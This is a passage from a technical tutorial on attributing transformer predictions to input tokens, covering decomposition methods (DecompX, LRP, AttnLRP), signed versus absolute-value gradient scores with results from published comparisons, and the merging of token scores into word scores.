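Scoring every token in every layer takes about as much computation as one forward pass per token, similar to leave-one-out. The scores are unsigned, since cosine distance only measures how much a vector's direction changed. To score the original input tokens, the analyst has to combine the scores from all layers, for instance with rollout.

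### One vector for each input token

A full decomposition avoids rollout by keeping the contributions separate throughout the network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, represent the vector at each position as a sum with one vector for each input token:

$$x_i^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{i \leftarrow k}^\ell.$$

The vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}^\ell$ is the part of position $i$ in layer $\ell$ that comes from input token $k$. At the start, each position contains only its own token. The attention block moves all the parts with the same attention weights, and the normalisation step divides them by the same standard deviation. The output matrix then turns each part into a signed contribution to the target. These contributions add up to the model's output if the method also divides up the biases, the constant vectors that many layers add.

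The feed-forward blocks are harder to split because their activation function is not linear. DecompX replaces the function $g$ with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the current input $u$:

$$g(u) = \frac{g(u)}{u} \sum_k u_k, \qquad \text{where } u = \sum_k u_k.$$

Suppose the activation function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one token contributes 1 to the input and another contributes −3, the total is −2 and the output is 0. The line that replaces the function then has a slope of zero, so both tokens receive a score of zero. Without the second token, the output would be 1. The decomposition correctly accounts for the actual output, but it doesn't necessarily predict the output when a token is removed.

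Modarressi and colleagues compared attribution methods by masking the highest-scoring tokens in the inputs of BERT classifiers and measuring the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, where a larger fall is better. One of the methods, GlobEnc, combines vector norms with rollout.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | MNLI (logical inference) | QNLI (questions) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
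|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Part of DecompX's lead probably comes from its signed scores. DecompX masks the tokens that support the predicted label, while the other methods in this comparison gave unsigned scores and may also have masked tokens that opposed that label. Without the final step, which connects the vectors to a label, DecompX did much worse. Modarressi and colleagues tested only English classifiers and didn't have the resources to evaluate generative models.

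### Decomposing the logits of a decoder

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, applied a similar idea to models that generate text. They write the vector of logits $z_i$ after position $i$ as

$$z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} z'_{i,k} + b_i.$$

The vector $z'_{i,k}$ is the contribution of input token $k$ to every logit in the vocabulary, and $b_i$ collects the biases. Unlike DecompX, the method doesn't divide the biases among the tokens.

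The two methods also replace the activation function with different lines. Oh and Schuler use the tangent, the line with the same slope as the function at the current input, and add its intercept to $b_i$. For example, an activation function might turn an input of 2 into 1 and have a slope of 0.8 at that point. A token that supplies 1.5 of the input then receives 0.75 from DecompX, whose line has a slope of 0.5. With the tangent it receives 1.2, and −0.6 goes to the bias term. Both methods reproduce the output exactly, so we can't tell from that which scores are better.

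To score a token, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution from the logits and compute the change in the log-probability of the next token $w$:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z_i)_w - \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z_i - z'_{i,k})_w.$$

This takes less computation than leave-one-out because one forward pass gives every token's contribution. But the subtraction keeps the attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes at the values they had with the token present, while in leave-one-out they can all change.

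The scores for a model with 125 million parameters correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms on newspaper articles and other texts. The correlation with attention was highest in the first layer, before attention had mixed the tokens. Oh and Schuler found that the model relied mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical relations or on references to the same person or thing. Negative scores were rare and had no clear relationship to the predicted token.

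Memory limits both decompositions. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary forward pass has 1,000 vectors in each layer. A full decomposition has up to a million, or about half that in a decoder, since later tokens can't contribute to earlier positions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. The logit of the chosen token is the total amount of relevance, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe the principle as conservation. With $R_t^\ell$ as the relevance of position $t$ in layer $\ell$,

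$$\sum_t R_t^0 = \sum_t R_t^1 = \cdots = \sum_t R_t^L = \ell_w,$$

where $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$. The relevance at layer 0 gives the token scores. Strictly, the total stays the same only if the model has no biases, because biases absorb some of the relevance.

For a linear layer, a common rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added. If $z_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to output $z_j$, and $\epsilon$ a small positive number, then

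$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output, which is therefore 2, and the output's relevance is also 2. With $\epsilon = 0$, the inputs receive 3 and −1. If they had contributed 3 and −2.9 instead, the output would be 0.1, and the same relevance would be split into 60 and −58. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 reduces these numbers to 30 and −29, but their sum is 1, so half the relevance is lost.

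LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged. The usual extension to transformers treats the standard deviation in the normalisation step as a constant. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so the values receive all the relevance and the keys and queries receive none. Under these rules, and without biases, LRP with a very small $\epsilon$ should give the same scores as DecompX, because both use the same slopes. LRP needs much less memory but must repeat the backward pass for each target. Arras and colleagues show that it can run as a modified form of gradient × input, so it takes about one forward and one backward pass.

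### AttnLRP's rules

Treating attention weights as constants misses the influence of tokens that direct attention elsewhere. For example, if a prompt describes a black dog and a white cat and then asks for the dog's colour, the word "dog" in the question may lead a head to attend to "black". With constant weights, "black" receives credit for its content, but "dog" receives none for directing attention there.

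AttnLRP, a newer version of LRP, gives part of the relevance to the attention weights. As Arras and colleagues explain, it divides the relevance of a product $z_a z_b = z_j$ equally:

$$R_a = R_b = 0.5\, R_j.$$

At each product of an attention weight and a value, half the relevance therefore goes to the weight. To pass it back through the softmax function, AttnLRP uses gradient × input. If $s_m$ is a match between a query and a key before the softmax, $\alpha_m$ is the resulting weight and $R_{\alpha_m}$ is that weight's relevance, this gives

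$$R_{s_m} = s_m \Big(R_{\alpha_m} - \alpha_m \sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

The relevance of $s_m$ then continues to the query and the key. The softmax step doesn't conserve the total relevance. If all the matches are zero, the softmax still produces equal, nonzero weights, but its inputs all receive zero relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias.

### Comparing the methods on verbs and subjects

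Arras and colleagues noticed that the papers on these methods had compared them with different alternatives. ALTI-Logit, a version of ALTI that decomposes a chosen logit, had outperformed gradients and rollout. LRP had outperformed gradient × input and several attention methods, and AttnLRP had outperformed LRP. But no study had compared ALTI-Logit with either form of LRP.

One benchmark tests attribution methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, using real sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. For each sentence, the method gives every token a relevance score for the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". The benchmark then measures how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

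Like Yin and Neubig's test, the benchmark assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, but other words can also indicate the right form, as "Both" does in "Both of the dogs are". A method that correctly identified such a word as the one the model used would score lower.

The methods also differ in how much of the logit they assign to tokens. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the outputs of the feed-forward blocks back to the input. Its token scores and the separate contributions of these blocks add up to the logit, so the token scores alone can leave much of it unexplained. LRP and AttnLRP trace relevance through the feed-forward blocks and can assign it to single neurons as well as tokens.

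### Why relevance differs from leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about cases where a token's propagated relevance does not match the effect of removing that token. Such mismatches can arise from the rules for products and the softmax.

For the product of two inputs that both equal 1, AttnLRP assigns each input a score of 0.5, while leave-one-out assigns each a score of 1. The difference is the same for both inputs, so it wouldn't change their ranking.

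When AttnLRP divides relevance among three multiplied factors, the result depends on the order of multiplication. Some attention variants have no softmax, so a program can compute the product of query, key and value in two orders. If it multiplies the query by the key first, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the value and a quarter each to the query and the key. If it multiplies the key by the value first, the query gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The choice of order changes the relevance scores but not the model's output or the leave-one-out scores.

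The softmax rule can miss a token's influence when a head puts almost all its attention on that token. If the token's weight is close to 1 and has nearly all the relevance, the bracket in the formula is close to zero, so the query and key receive almost no relevance. Yet removing the token would force the head to attend to something else, which could change the output a lot. Gradients have the same saturation problem. Treating the attention weights as constants avoids both rules, but then the method can't credit a token for directing attention.

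### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* keeps the raw attention weights but learns how much each head should count. Some heads may track the text that an answer depends on, while others attend mostly to punctuation or to the start of the prompt. For a piece of text $s$, the score has the form

$$\phi_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell,h}\, \bar{\alpha}_{\ell,h}(s),$$

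where $\bar{\alpha}_{\ell,h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$ from the generated tokens, and $\theta_{\ell,h}$ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the method removes parts of many example prompts, measures how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits the scores to predict these changes.

The removals take a lot of computation, but they happen only during training. Afterwards, scoring a new answer requires only its attention weights, and the results are about as good as those of methods that remove many pieces of text for each answer. But the coefficients are specific to one model, so a different model needs new training runs. They may also be less accurate for kinds of text missing from the training examples. Since the method learns from removals, it has the same problems they do, including unnatural inputs and repeated evidence.

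### Whether one number per token is enough

Most scores invite the reader to add them up, as if each token contributed a fixed amount. An additive function of a text has the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i).$$

SLALOM, short for softmax-linked additive log-odds model, is based on the argument that transformers can't represent additive functions. Suppose a transformer without positional information receives the same token $t$ several times. All the value vectors are equal, so their weighted average is the same for one copy as for ten. The feed-forward block therefore also receives the same vector in each case, and the argument repeats in the next layer. The output can't depend on the number of copies, but an additive function changes by $w(t)$ with each copy, so the two can agree only if $w(t)$ is zero.

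Real language models have position information and often a special token at the start of the text, which let them distinguish one copy from ten, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly. It still gives a reason to expect that repeated evidence won't simply add up.

SLALOM gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and combines them in the same way as attention:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_{j} \exp(s(t_j))}\, v(t_i).$$

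For example, a token with a value of 4 produces an output of 4 on its own. Adding a neutral token with a value of 0 and the same importance lowers the output to 2. Leave-one-out therefore gives the neutral token a score of −2, which looks like evidence against the prediction, although the token only took attention away from the other one. A single score can't distinguish evidence against an output from dilution of the evidence for it. Dilution might account for some of the negative scores that attribution methods give to punctuation.

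## From a vector to one score per token, and why absolute values are taken

Gradient methods give each token a vector with one number for every dimension of its embedding. The analyst then reduces the vector to a single score, usually with one of four rules. For token $i$ with the vector $v_i = (v_{i,1}, \dots, v_{i,d})$, they are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_{i,j}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} v_{i,j}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |v_{i,j}|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} v_{i,j}^2}.$$

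Take two invented tokens with four dimensions each, A = (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, −0.3) and B = (0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05).

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| Mean | −0.025 | 0.075 | B |
| L1 norm | 1.3 | 0.3 | A |
| L2 norm | 0.71 | 0.16 | A |

The ranking flips because A's positive entries add up to 0.6 and its negative entries to −0.7, so they nearly cancel in the sum, but both add to the norms. B's entries are all positive, so its sum equals its L1 norm.

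The mean always ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, since every token's vector has the same number of dimensions. The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently, because the L2 norm gives relatively more weight to large entries. For example, the vector (0.8, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.8 under both norms, while (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) scores 1.2 under L1 and 0.6 under L2.

### What the rules measure

According to Ferrando and colleagues, analysts commonly take a norm of the plain gradient, whereas gradient × input sums the vector's entries, which gives the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. If A's vector came from gradient × input, we would predict from its score of −0.1 that setting A's embedding to zero raises the target by 0.1.

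The L2 norm of the plain gradient $g$ measures the target's sensitivity to a small move of the embedding in the most effective direction. The L1 norm measures its sensitivity when every entry of the embedding can change by up to a small amount $\epsilon$, in which case the target changes by at most about $\epsilon \|g\|_1$. The sum of the entries of $g$ is much less useful. It measures how fast the target changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning in text.

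The norm of the gradient × input vector is harder to interpret because it depends on the axes used to describe the embedding. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (1, −1). The products are 1 and −1, so their sum, the dot product, is 0 and their L2 norm is 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the embedding's coordinates to (1.41, 0) and the gradient's to (0, −1.41). Both products are then 0, and so is their norm. The dot product and the length of the plain gradient stay the same.

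Ferrando and colleagues describe how a linear network can undo such a rotation in its next layer, which leaves the output unchanged. Functions that act on each entry separately prevent this, so a real model's axes are not entirely arbitrary. An analyst who takes the norm of gradient × input is still assuming that those axes are meaningful.

### The case for absolute values

The simplest argument for taking absolute values is that a token still matters if it lowers the target. If someone wants to know which parts of a prompt the model used, a word that made the output much less likely belongs near the top of the list. Sorting signed scores from high to low puts that word last, below words with no effect.

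Another argument for taking absolute values is that a token can push the target up through some dimensions and down through others, and a sum near zero hides this. In the example, A has much larger entries than B but a smaller sum. For gradient × input, however, the argument is weaker than it looks. If the two effects really cancel, removing the token would hardly change the target, so a score near zero correctly measures its contribution. Cancellation is a problem mainly when the analyst wants to know whether the model responds to the token at all, or when the entries are too inaccurate for their sum to be reliable.

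Taking a norm of the plain gradient discards the signs of its entries, but those signs are of little use. A positive entry means that the target would rise if that number in the embedding rose. A larger number doesn't mean that the word is more strongly present, so the sign doesn't show whether the word supports or opposes the output.

### The case against absolute values

Unsigned scores don't show whether a token supported or opposed the output. A chart for the waiter example would make both "un" and "help" look like reasons for "rude", because readers usually assume that a highlighted word helped produce the output.

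Absolute values also break completeness. If A and B were the only tokens and their vectors came from integrated gradients, the signed sums would add up to 0.2, the total change in the target. Their L1 norms add up to 1.6 and their L2 norms to about 0.87, and neither total corresponds to a change in the output. A statement such as "this word accounts for 40% of the score" then describes the word's share of the highlighting, not of the logit.

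Finally, a norm accumulates random errors that can cancel in a sum. Suppose a token with 2,048 dimensions contributes nothing, and each entry has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The sum of the errors will typically be within about 0.05 of zero, but the L1 norm will be about 1.63, because every error counts as positive. If the token contributed 0.5, spread evenly over the dimensions, the sum would rise to about 0.5, but the L1 norm would rise only to about 1.68. The L2 norm of the errors alone is much smaller, about 0.045, but averaging it over many examples doesn't reduce it, whereas the average of the signed sums approaches zero.

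The floor is probably higher for tokens with larger gradients or embeddings, because the errors are larger there, so it can change the tokens' ranking. A floor that is equal for all tokens wouldn't change the ranking much. An analyst who averages several noisy runs, as SmoothGrad does, can reduce this effect by averaging the signed vectors first and taking the norm afterwards.

### Three places to take an absolute value

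A study that mentions "absolute attribution scores" may mean any of three operations, which give different results.

| Where the analyst takes the absolute value | Score of A | Score of B | What the score loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dimension, before adding | 1.3 | 0.3 | signs and cancellation within the token |
| The token's sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | the sign of the token's total |
| Each token's score, when merging the tokens of a word | 0.1 | 0.3 | cancellation between the tokens as well |

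Taking the absolute value of the sum keeps B ahead of A. The ranking flips only if the absolute values are taken before summing. The absolute value of the sum measures the size of the token's net contribution, so it is often the better choice for gradient × input and integrated gradients when only the size matters. Taking absolute values when merging tokens into words affects the word score. If A and B formed one word, their signed scores would add up to 0.2 and their absolute values to 0.4.

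Software can take absolute values without the analyst noticing. The method many papers call saliency returns the absolute value of each gradient entry, so averaging its output gives the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions. Other papers use "gradient with mean" for the average of the signed entries. The two scores behave very differently in tests, although their names suggest they are the same.

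### Agreement across translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the mean and the L2 norm without removing any words. They trained two small multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave the models the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

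A separate program matched the words of each translation to the English words. When several words corresponded to one English word, as "20 Uhr" does to "8pm", Zaman and Belinkov added the scores of those words. They then computed the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores. A translation is ordinary text with the same meaning, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs created by deleting or masking words.

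| Vector for each word | Correlation with the mean | Correlation with the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0588 | 0.7202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1878 | 0.6095 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient entries) | 0.5676 | 0.5664 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.0026 | 0.5664 |
| The embedding itself | 0.5552 | 0.6965 |

The L2 norm greatly raised the correlation for gradient × input and integrated gradients. It made no difference to saliency, whose entries were already absolute. But switching from the mean to the L2 norm both removes the signs and replaces an average with a length, so the results for gradient × input alone can't show which change mattered.

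The saliency and guided backpropagation rows help to separate them. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through one activation function, ReLU, which neither model uses in its transformer layers. It should therefore return the ordinary gradient with its signs, and its L2 result is identical to saliency's. Averaging this gradient gives a correlation of 0.0026 when the signs are kept and 0.5676 when absolute values are taken. Without the signs, the choice between the L1 and L2 norms hardly matters. The comparison leaves out the absolute value of the sum, so it can't show whether the low correlation came from the sign of the total or from cancellation within it.

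Agreement across translations doesn't prove that a method is faithful. Zaman and Belinkov start from Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs, but a method that gives similar explanations can also be unfaithful. For example, one that scored every word by how rare it is would agree well across languages but wouldn't explain the model's prediction.

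The last row of the table comes close to such a method. It scores each word by the length of its embedding, which doesn't depend on the model's prediction, yet its correlation of 0.6965 is higher than that of every other method but gradient × input with the L2 norm. Even the mean of the embedding's entries agrees better across translations than signed integrated gradients. Much of the 0.7202 for gradient × input may therefore come from the input rather than the gradient. Zaman and Belinkov found that matching words at random brings the correlations close to zero, but that only shows that the test depends on matching the right words.

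They also ran the usual removal test, where the choice of reduction mattered much less. For gradient × input, the prediction's probability dropped by an average of 0.2945 with the mean and 0.3146 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, the average drops were 0.3043 with the mean and 0.3098 with the L2 norm. They attribute the small differences to noise from unnatural inputs. The length of the embedding again did well, with a drop of 0.3111, ahead of leave-one-out, LIME and sampled Shapley values. This suggests that the removal test didn't distinguish well between a real explanation and a list of informative words, so it isn't strong evidence that the choice of reduction is unimportant.

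### Planted shortcuts

Planting an artificial rule in the training data gives a better idea of which words the model really used. In the experiment that an earlier section described for its baselines, Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule, which they call shortcuts:

- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is present
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label

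They inserted the tokens into copies of real film reviews and online comments and labeled the copies according to the rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules with several tokens, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so the model had to learn the whole rule.

Each model was tested on new examples that all contained a shortcut, to confirm that it had learned the rule. The models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range over three datasets and three rules. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order.

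| Method and reduction | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input, dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, mask or unknown-word baseline, dot product | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 perturbations, unknown-word token | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, a norm of the plain gradient beat every more elaborate method, while the signed mean of the same gradient was one of the worst methods. The signed mean seems to have done badly because of its sign. On short reviews with a single planted token, it ranked that token first in 41% of cases, but the token's average rank was 12. Its average rank in the other cases must therefore have been about 20, and the reviews averaged only about 20 tokens, so the token was apparently either at the top or near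 the bottom. The absolute value of the mean might have put it at the top in both cases, but Bastings and colleagues tested only the signed mean and the two norms.

The results do not show that norms are better in general. On the LSTM, the dot product found the single planted token every time on all three datasets, while the norms of the gradient found only about half of the planted tokens in most conditions. The experiment used only dot products for gradient × input and integrated gradients, so it doesn't show whether a norm would have improved them.

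The test also measures only how well a method locates the important tokens. It doesn't include a planted token that counts against the predicted label, so an unsigned score isn't penalized for leaving out the sign. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for finding simple combinations of tokens that determine a BERT classifier's label, even though other researchers had rejected it for giving only positive scores.

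### Human highlights, masking and confidence

An earlier paper, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), compared the mean and the L2 norm on three classification tasks with BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. The next table shows BERT's results on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

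| Method and reduction | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Performance left after masking (lower is better) | Error in predicting confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, mean | 0.614 | 37.98 | 0.078 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.615 | 38.01 | 0.078 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.356 | 56.98 | 0.079 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 37.05 | 0.078 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 | 0.087 |

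The mean and the L2 norm gave almost the same results for saliency on all three measures. For gradient × input, they were close only on the confidence measure. On the other two, the L2 norm did far better, and the mean was no better than random scores in the masking test.

The agreement with human highlights is weak evidence for the norm, because the annotators marked words only as relevant or not and had no mark for words that counted against the label. The masking test is more informative because it masks tokens in order of decreasing score, which should favour signed scores by removing the tokens that support the label first. The signed mean still failed, so on this task its problem was more than a mismatch with what the annotators were asked to mark.

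The mean may do poorly because positive and negative entries cancel. This fits the figures better than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because the mean of saliency averages just as many values and does well. The mean and the norm of saliency gave nearly identical results, which suggests that its entries were absolute here too and so could not cancel.

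The confidence measure gave the clearest evidence for keeping signs. For each text, Atanasova and colleagues compared the scores for the predicted label with those for the other labels and used the difference to predict how confident the model was. For the convolutional network with gradient × input, taking the mean gave a lower average error than taking the L2 norm on all three tasks (0.110 against 0.140, 0.071 against 0.130, and 0.090 against 0.114). A model is confident when the evidence for one label outweighs the evidence for the others, and a norm doesn't show which label the evidence supports. For BERT and the LSTM, the mean and the norm did about equally well.

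### Applying the results to text generators

These three experiments used classifiers from 2022 or earlier, all tiny by current standards. BERT has about 110 million parameters, while a mid-sized Llama model has 8 billion. The experiments' rankings may not hold for models that generate text.

There is also a technical reason to expect differences. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding a constant to every entry before this step does not change the output, so the entries of the gradient with respect to the vector add up to zero, apart from rounding errors. Multiplying the vector by a positive number has practically no effect either, so the dot product of the vector and the gradient is practically zero. Both signed scores are therefore mostly noise if an analyst takes the gradient before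 this step.

This may explain why the signed mean and the dot product did badly on BERT, while the dot product often did well on the LSTM, which has no such step. It remains a hypothesis because it depends on where each study took its gradients.

Decoders differ from BERT here. GPT-2 subtracts the mean before every block and after the last one, so the entries of a plain gradient at its embeddings still add up to zero. But the original vector also continues along the residual path without being rescaled, so the dot product of the gradient and the embedding doesn't have to be zero. Llama 2's normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so neither the sum nor the dot product has to be zero. The poor results of signed gradient × input on BERT are therefore not a good reason to reject it for a Llama model. The argument against averaging a plain gradient still applies,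 because the average measures the gradient along an arbitrary direction.

Sarti and colleagues used unsigned scores to study how a translation model chooses English pronouns. The model translated Turkish sentences of the form "O bir ..." with 49 occupations. The Turkish pronoun "o" has no gender, so the model has to choose between "he", "she" and "it". They scored the occupation's influence on the English pronoun with three gradient methods, taking the L2 norm each time. Occupations with a more uneven split of men and women in US labour statistics tended to score higher with the plain gradient and gradient × input (correlations of 0.25 and 0.22), but the correlation for integrated gradients was only 0.09.

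They then compared the scores for "she" with those for "he". The difference between the two probabilities was clearly related to the share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of magnitude 0.44. The difference between the occupation's two scores had practically zero correlation with that share, for both the plain gradient and gradient × input. For the pronoun's own scores, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.22 respectively. One likely reason the occupation's scores showed no relationship is that taking the norm had removed the vectors' direction before the scores were subtracted. An occupation that pushes the model strongly towards "he" and one that pushes it strongly towards "she" can have equally long vectors.

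Before relying on signed or unsigned scores for a large decoder, an analyst can test them by masking a few dozen tokens one at a time and measuring the change in the target. The test is whether the signed scores predict the direction of the change and the unsigned scores predict its size.

### Choosing between signed and unsigned scores

A score needs a sign only when reversing the direction of the token's influence would change the answer.

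| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Did this word make the output more or less likely? | signed sum from gradient × input or integrated gradients |
| How much of the change in the logit does each token account for? | signed sum from integrated gradients |
| Why did the model write "rude" instead of "friendly"? | signed sum, with the difference between the logits as the target |
| Which tokens made the largest net difference, in either direction? | absolute value of the signed sum |
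| Which tokens is the output most sensitive to? | L2 norm of the plain gradient |
| Where in a long prompt might a hidden trigger be? | L2 norm of the plain gradient first, then a signed score for the tokens it finds |

It is best to store the signed vectors, or at least the signed sums, whichever score the chart shows, because an analyst can't recover the signs from absolute values.

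## Merging token scores into word scores

After the reduction step, the prompt "The waiter was unhelpful and" has one score per token, or seven scores for five words. To get word scores, the analyst must decide which tokens belong to each word and how to merge their scores. Attribution software has defaults for both decisions, and these defaults can change which word ranks highest.

### Matching tokens to words

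The most dependable way to match tokens to words is to compare their positions in the original text.

1. Record each token's character span, which is where it starts and ends in the text.
2. Split the text into words separately, without looking at the tokens, and record each word's span.
3. Assign each token to the word that its span overlaps.
4. Merge the scores of the tokens in each word.
5. Check that the token spans cover every character except spaces, so that the pieces rebuild the text, and that no score is missing.

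In the example, "unhelpful" runs from position 15 to position 24, counting from 0. The spans of "un" (15 to 17), "help" (17 to 21) and "ful" (21 to 24) all lie inside it, so these three tokens belong to that word. Some tokenizers include the space before a word in the span of its first token. This doesn't change which word the token belongs to, because the space doesn't overlap any word.

Many tokenizers return the spans together with the tokens. If one doesn't, the analyst can decode the tokens one at a time and add up their lengths, but some tokens decode to an empty string. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports that this sometimes happened to the first token of a word in Llama-2 and Phi-2 because of the space before the word. In those cases, the study explained the prediction of the word's second token instead. An empty token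 in the input has a score but no characters, so a mapping based on decoded text can easily lose that score or shift all the later ones by one position.

Many programs rely on boundary markers instead of spans. These are symbols in the written form of the tokens.

| Marker | Kind of tokenizer | Meaning | "unhelpful" after a space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ▁ | SentencePiece, as in Llama 2 | a space comes before this token | ▁un, help, ful |
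| Ġ | byte-level BPE, as in GPT-2 and Llama 3 | a space comes before this token | Ġun, help, ful |
| ## | WordPiece, as in BERT | this token continues a word | un, ##help, ##ful |

Markers work on a saved list of tokens without the original text. But "▁" and "Ġ" record spaces, which don't always match word boundaries. In "unhelpful, and", the comma has no marker, so a program that attaches every unmarked token to the one before it treats "unhelpful," as a word. In "(unhelpful)", the token "un" has no marker because it follows a bracket, so the program includes the bracket in the word. The first word of a text often has no marker either, so if a beginning-of-text token comes before it, the program merges the two.

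*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) combines both approaches. It groups tokens by their markers, aligns the groups with the original text, and corrects errors caused by split words and punctuation. When the original text is available, however, character spans make the markers unnecessary.

### Cases that need a decision

**Punctuation.** It is usually better to give punctuation marks their own scores, because large negative scores for punctuation are common, as the study of sycophantic answers in an earlier section found. If the token scores for "unhelpful" add up to 0.5 and the comma after it scores −0.4, attaching the comma would lower the word's score to 0.1. Apostrophes in words such as "don't", hyphens in words such as "well-known" and decimal points in numbers are reasonable exceptions.

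**Special and chat-template tokens.** A beginning-of-text token and the tokens that mark up a chat don't belong to any word the user wrote, but they can still have high scores, as Nguyen found on factual questions. The analyst should add up these scores separately and report them, because deleting them would leave part of the target's change unexplained. Chat templates also insert ordinary text, such as the word "user" at the start of a turn, which a program can't recognise by token type. It is therefore safer to record where the user's text starts and ends, and to count everything outside it as template.

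When a token crosses a word boundary and covers a phrase such as "of the", its score belongs to the whole phrase, so the analyst should report the phrase as one unit. If one of the two words also has a token of its own, that token's score goes to the same unit.

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, "é" takes two bytes, most Chinese characters take three and most emoji take four, so a tokenizer that works on bytes may use several tokens for one character. These tokens don't decode to readable text on their own. Software often prints a replacement symbol for each, and joining the printed pieces doesn't rebuild the text. Giving each token the span of the whole character solves this, because the tokens then all overlap the same word.

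**Languages written without spaces.** Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally separate words with spaces, so a rule based on spaces would treat a whole sentence as one word. The analyst needs a word segmenter for the language, and different segmenters can split the same text differently. For example, 北京大学 (Peking University) can count as one word or as 北京 (Beijing) and 大学 (university). If the tokenizer has a single token for the name, it should stay whole even if the segmenter splits it. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so the same rule would split many words into parts. In such languages, it may be simpler to show scores for tokens or characters.

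### Five ways to merge the scores

*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports that earlier work on attribution for text generation mostly left scores at the token level, or took averages or maxima. We can compare the common rules on a new set of invented signed scores for "rude": "The" 0.1, "waiter" 0.5, "was" 0.1, "un" 0.9, "help" −0.6, "ful" 0.2 and "and" 0.2. They add up to 1.4. Let $W$ be the set of tokens in a word, $k$ their number and $\phi_i$ the score of token $i$.

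| Rule | Formula | "unhelpful" | Rank among the five words | Total for all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_{i \in W} \phi_i$ | 0.5 | tied for first | 1.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_{i \in W} \lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | 1.7 | first | 2.6 |
| Mean of absolute values | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W} \lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | 0.57 | first | 1.47 |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W} \phi_i$ | 0.17 | third | 1.07 |
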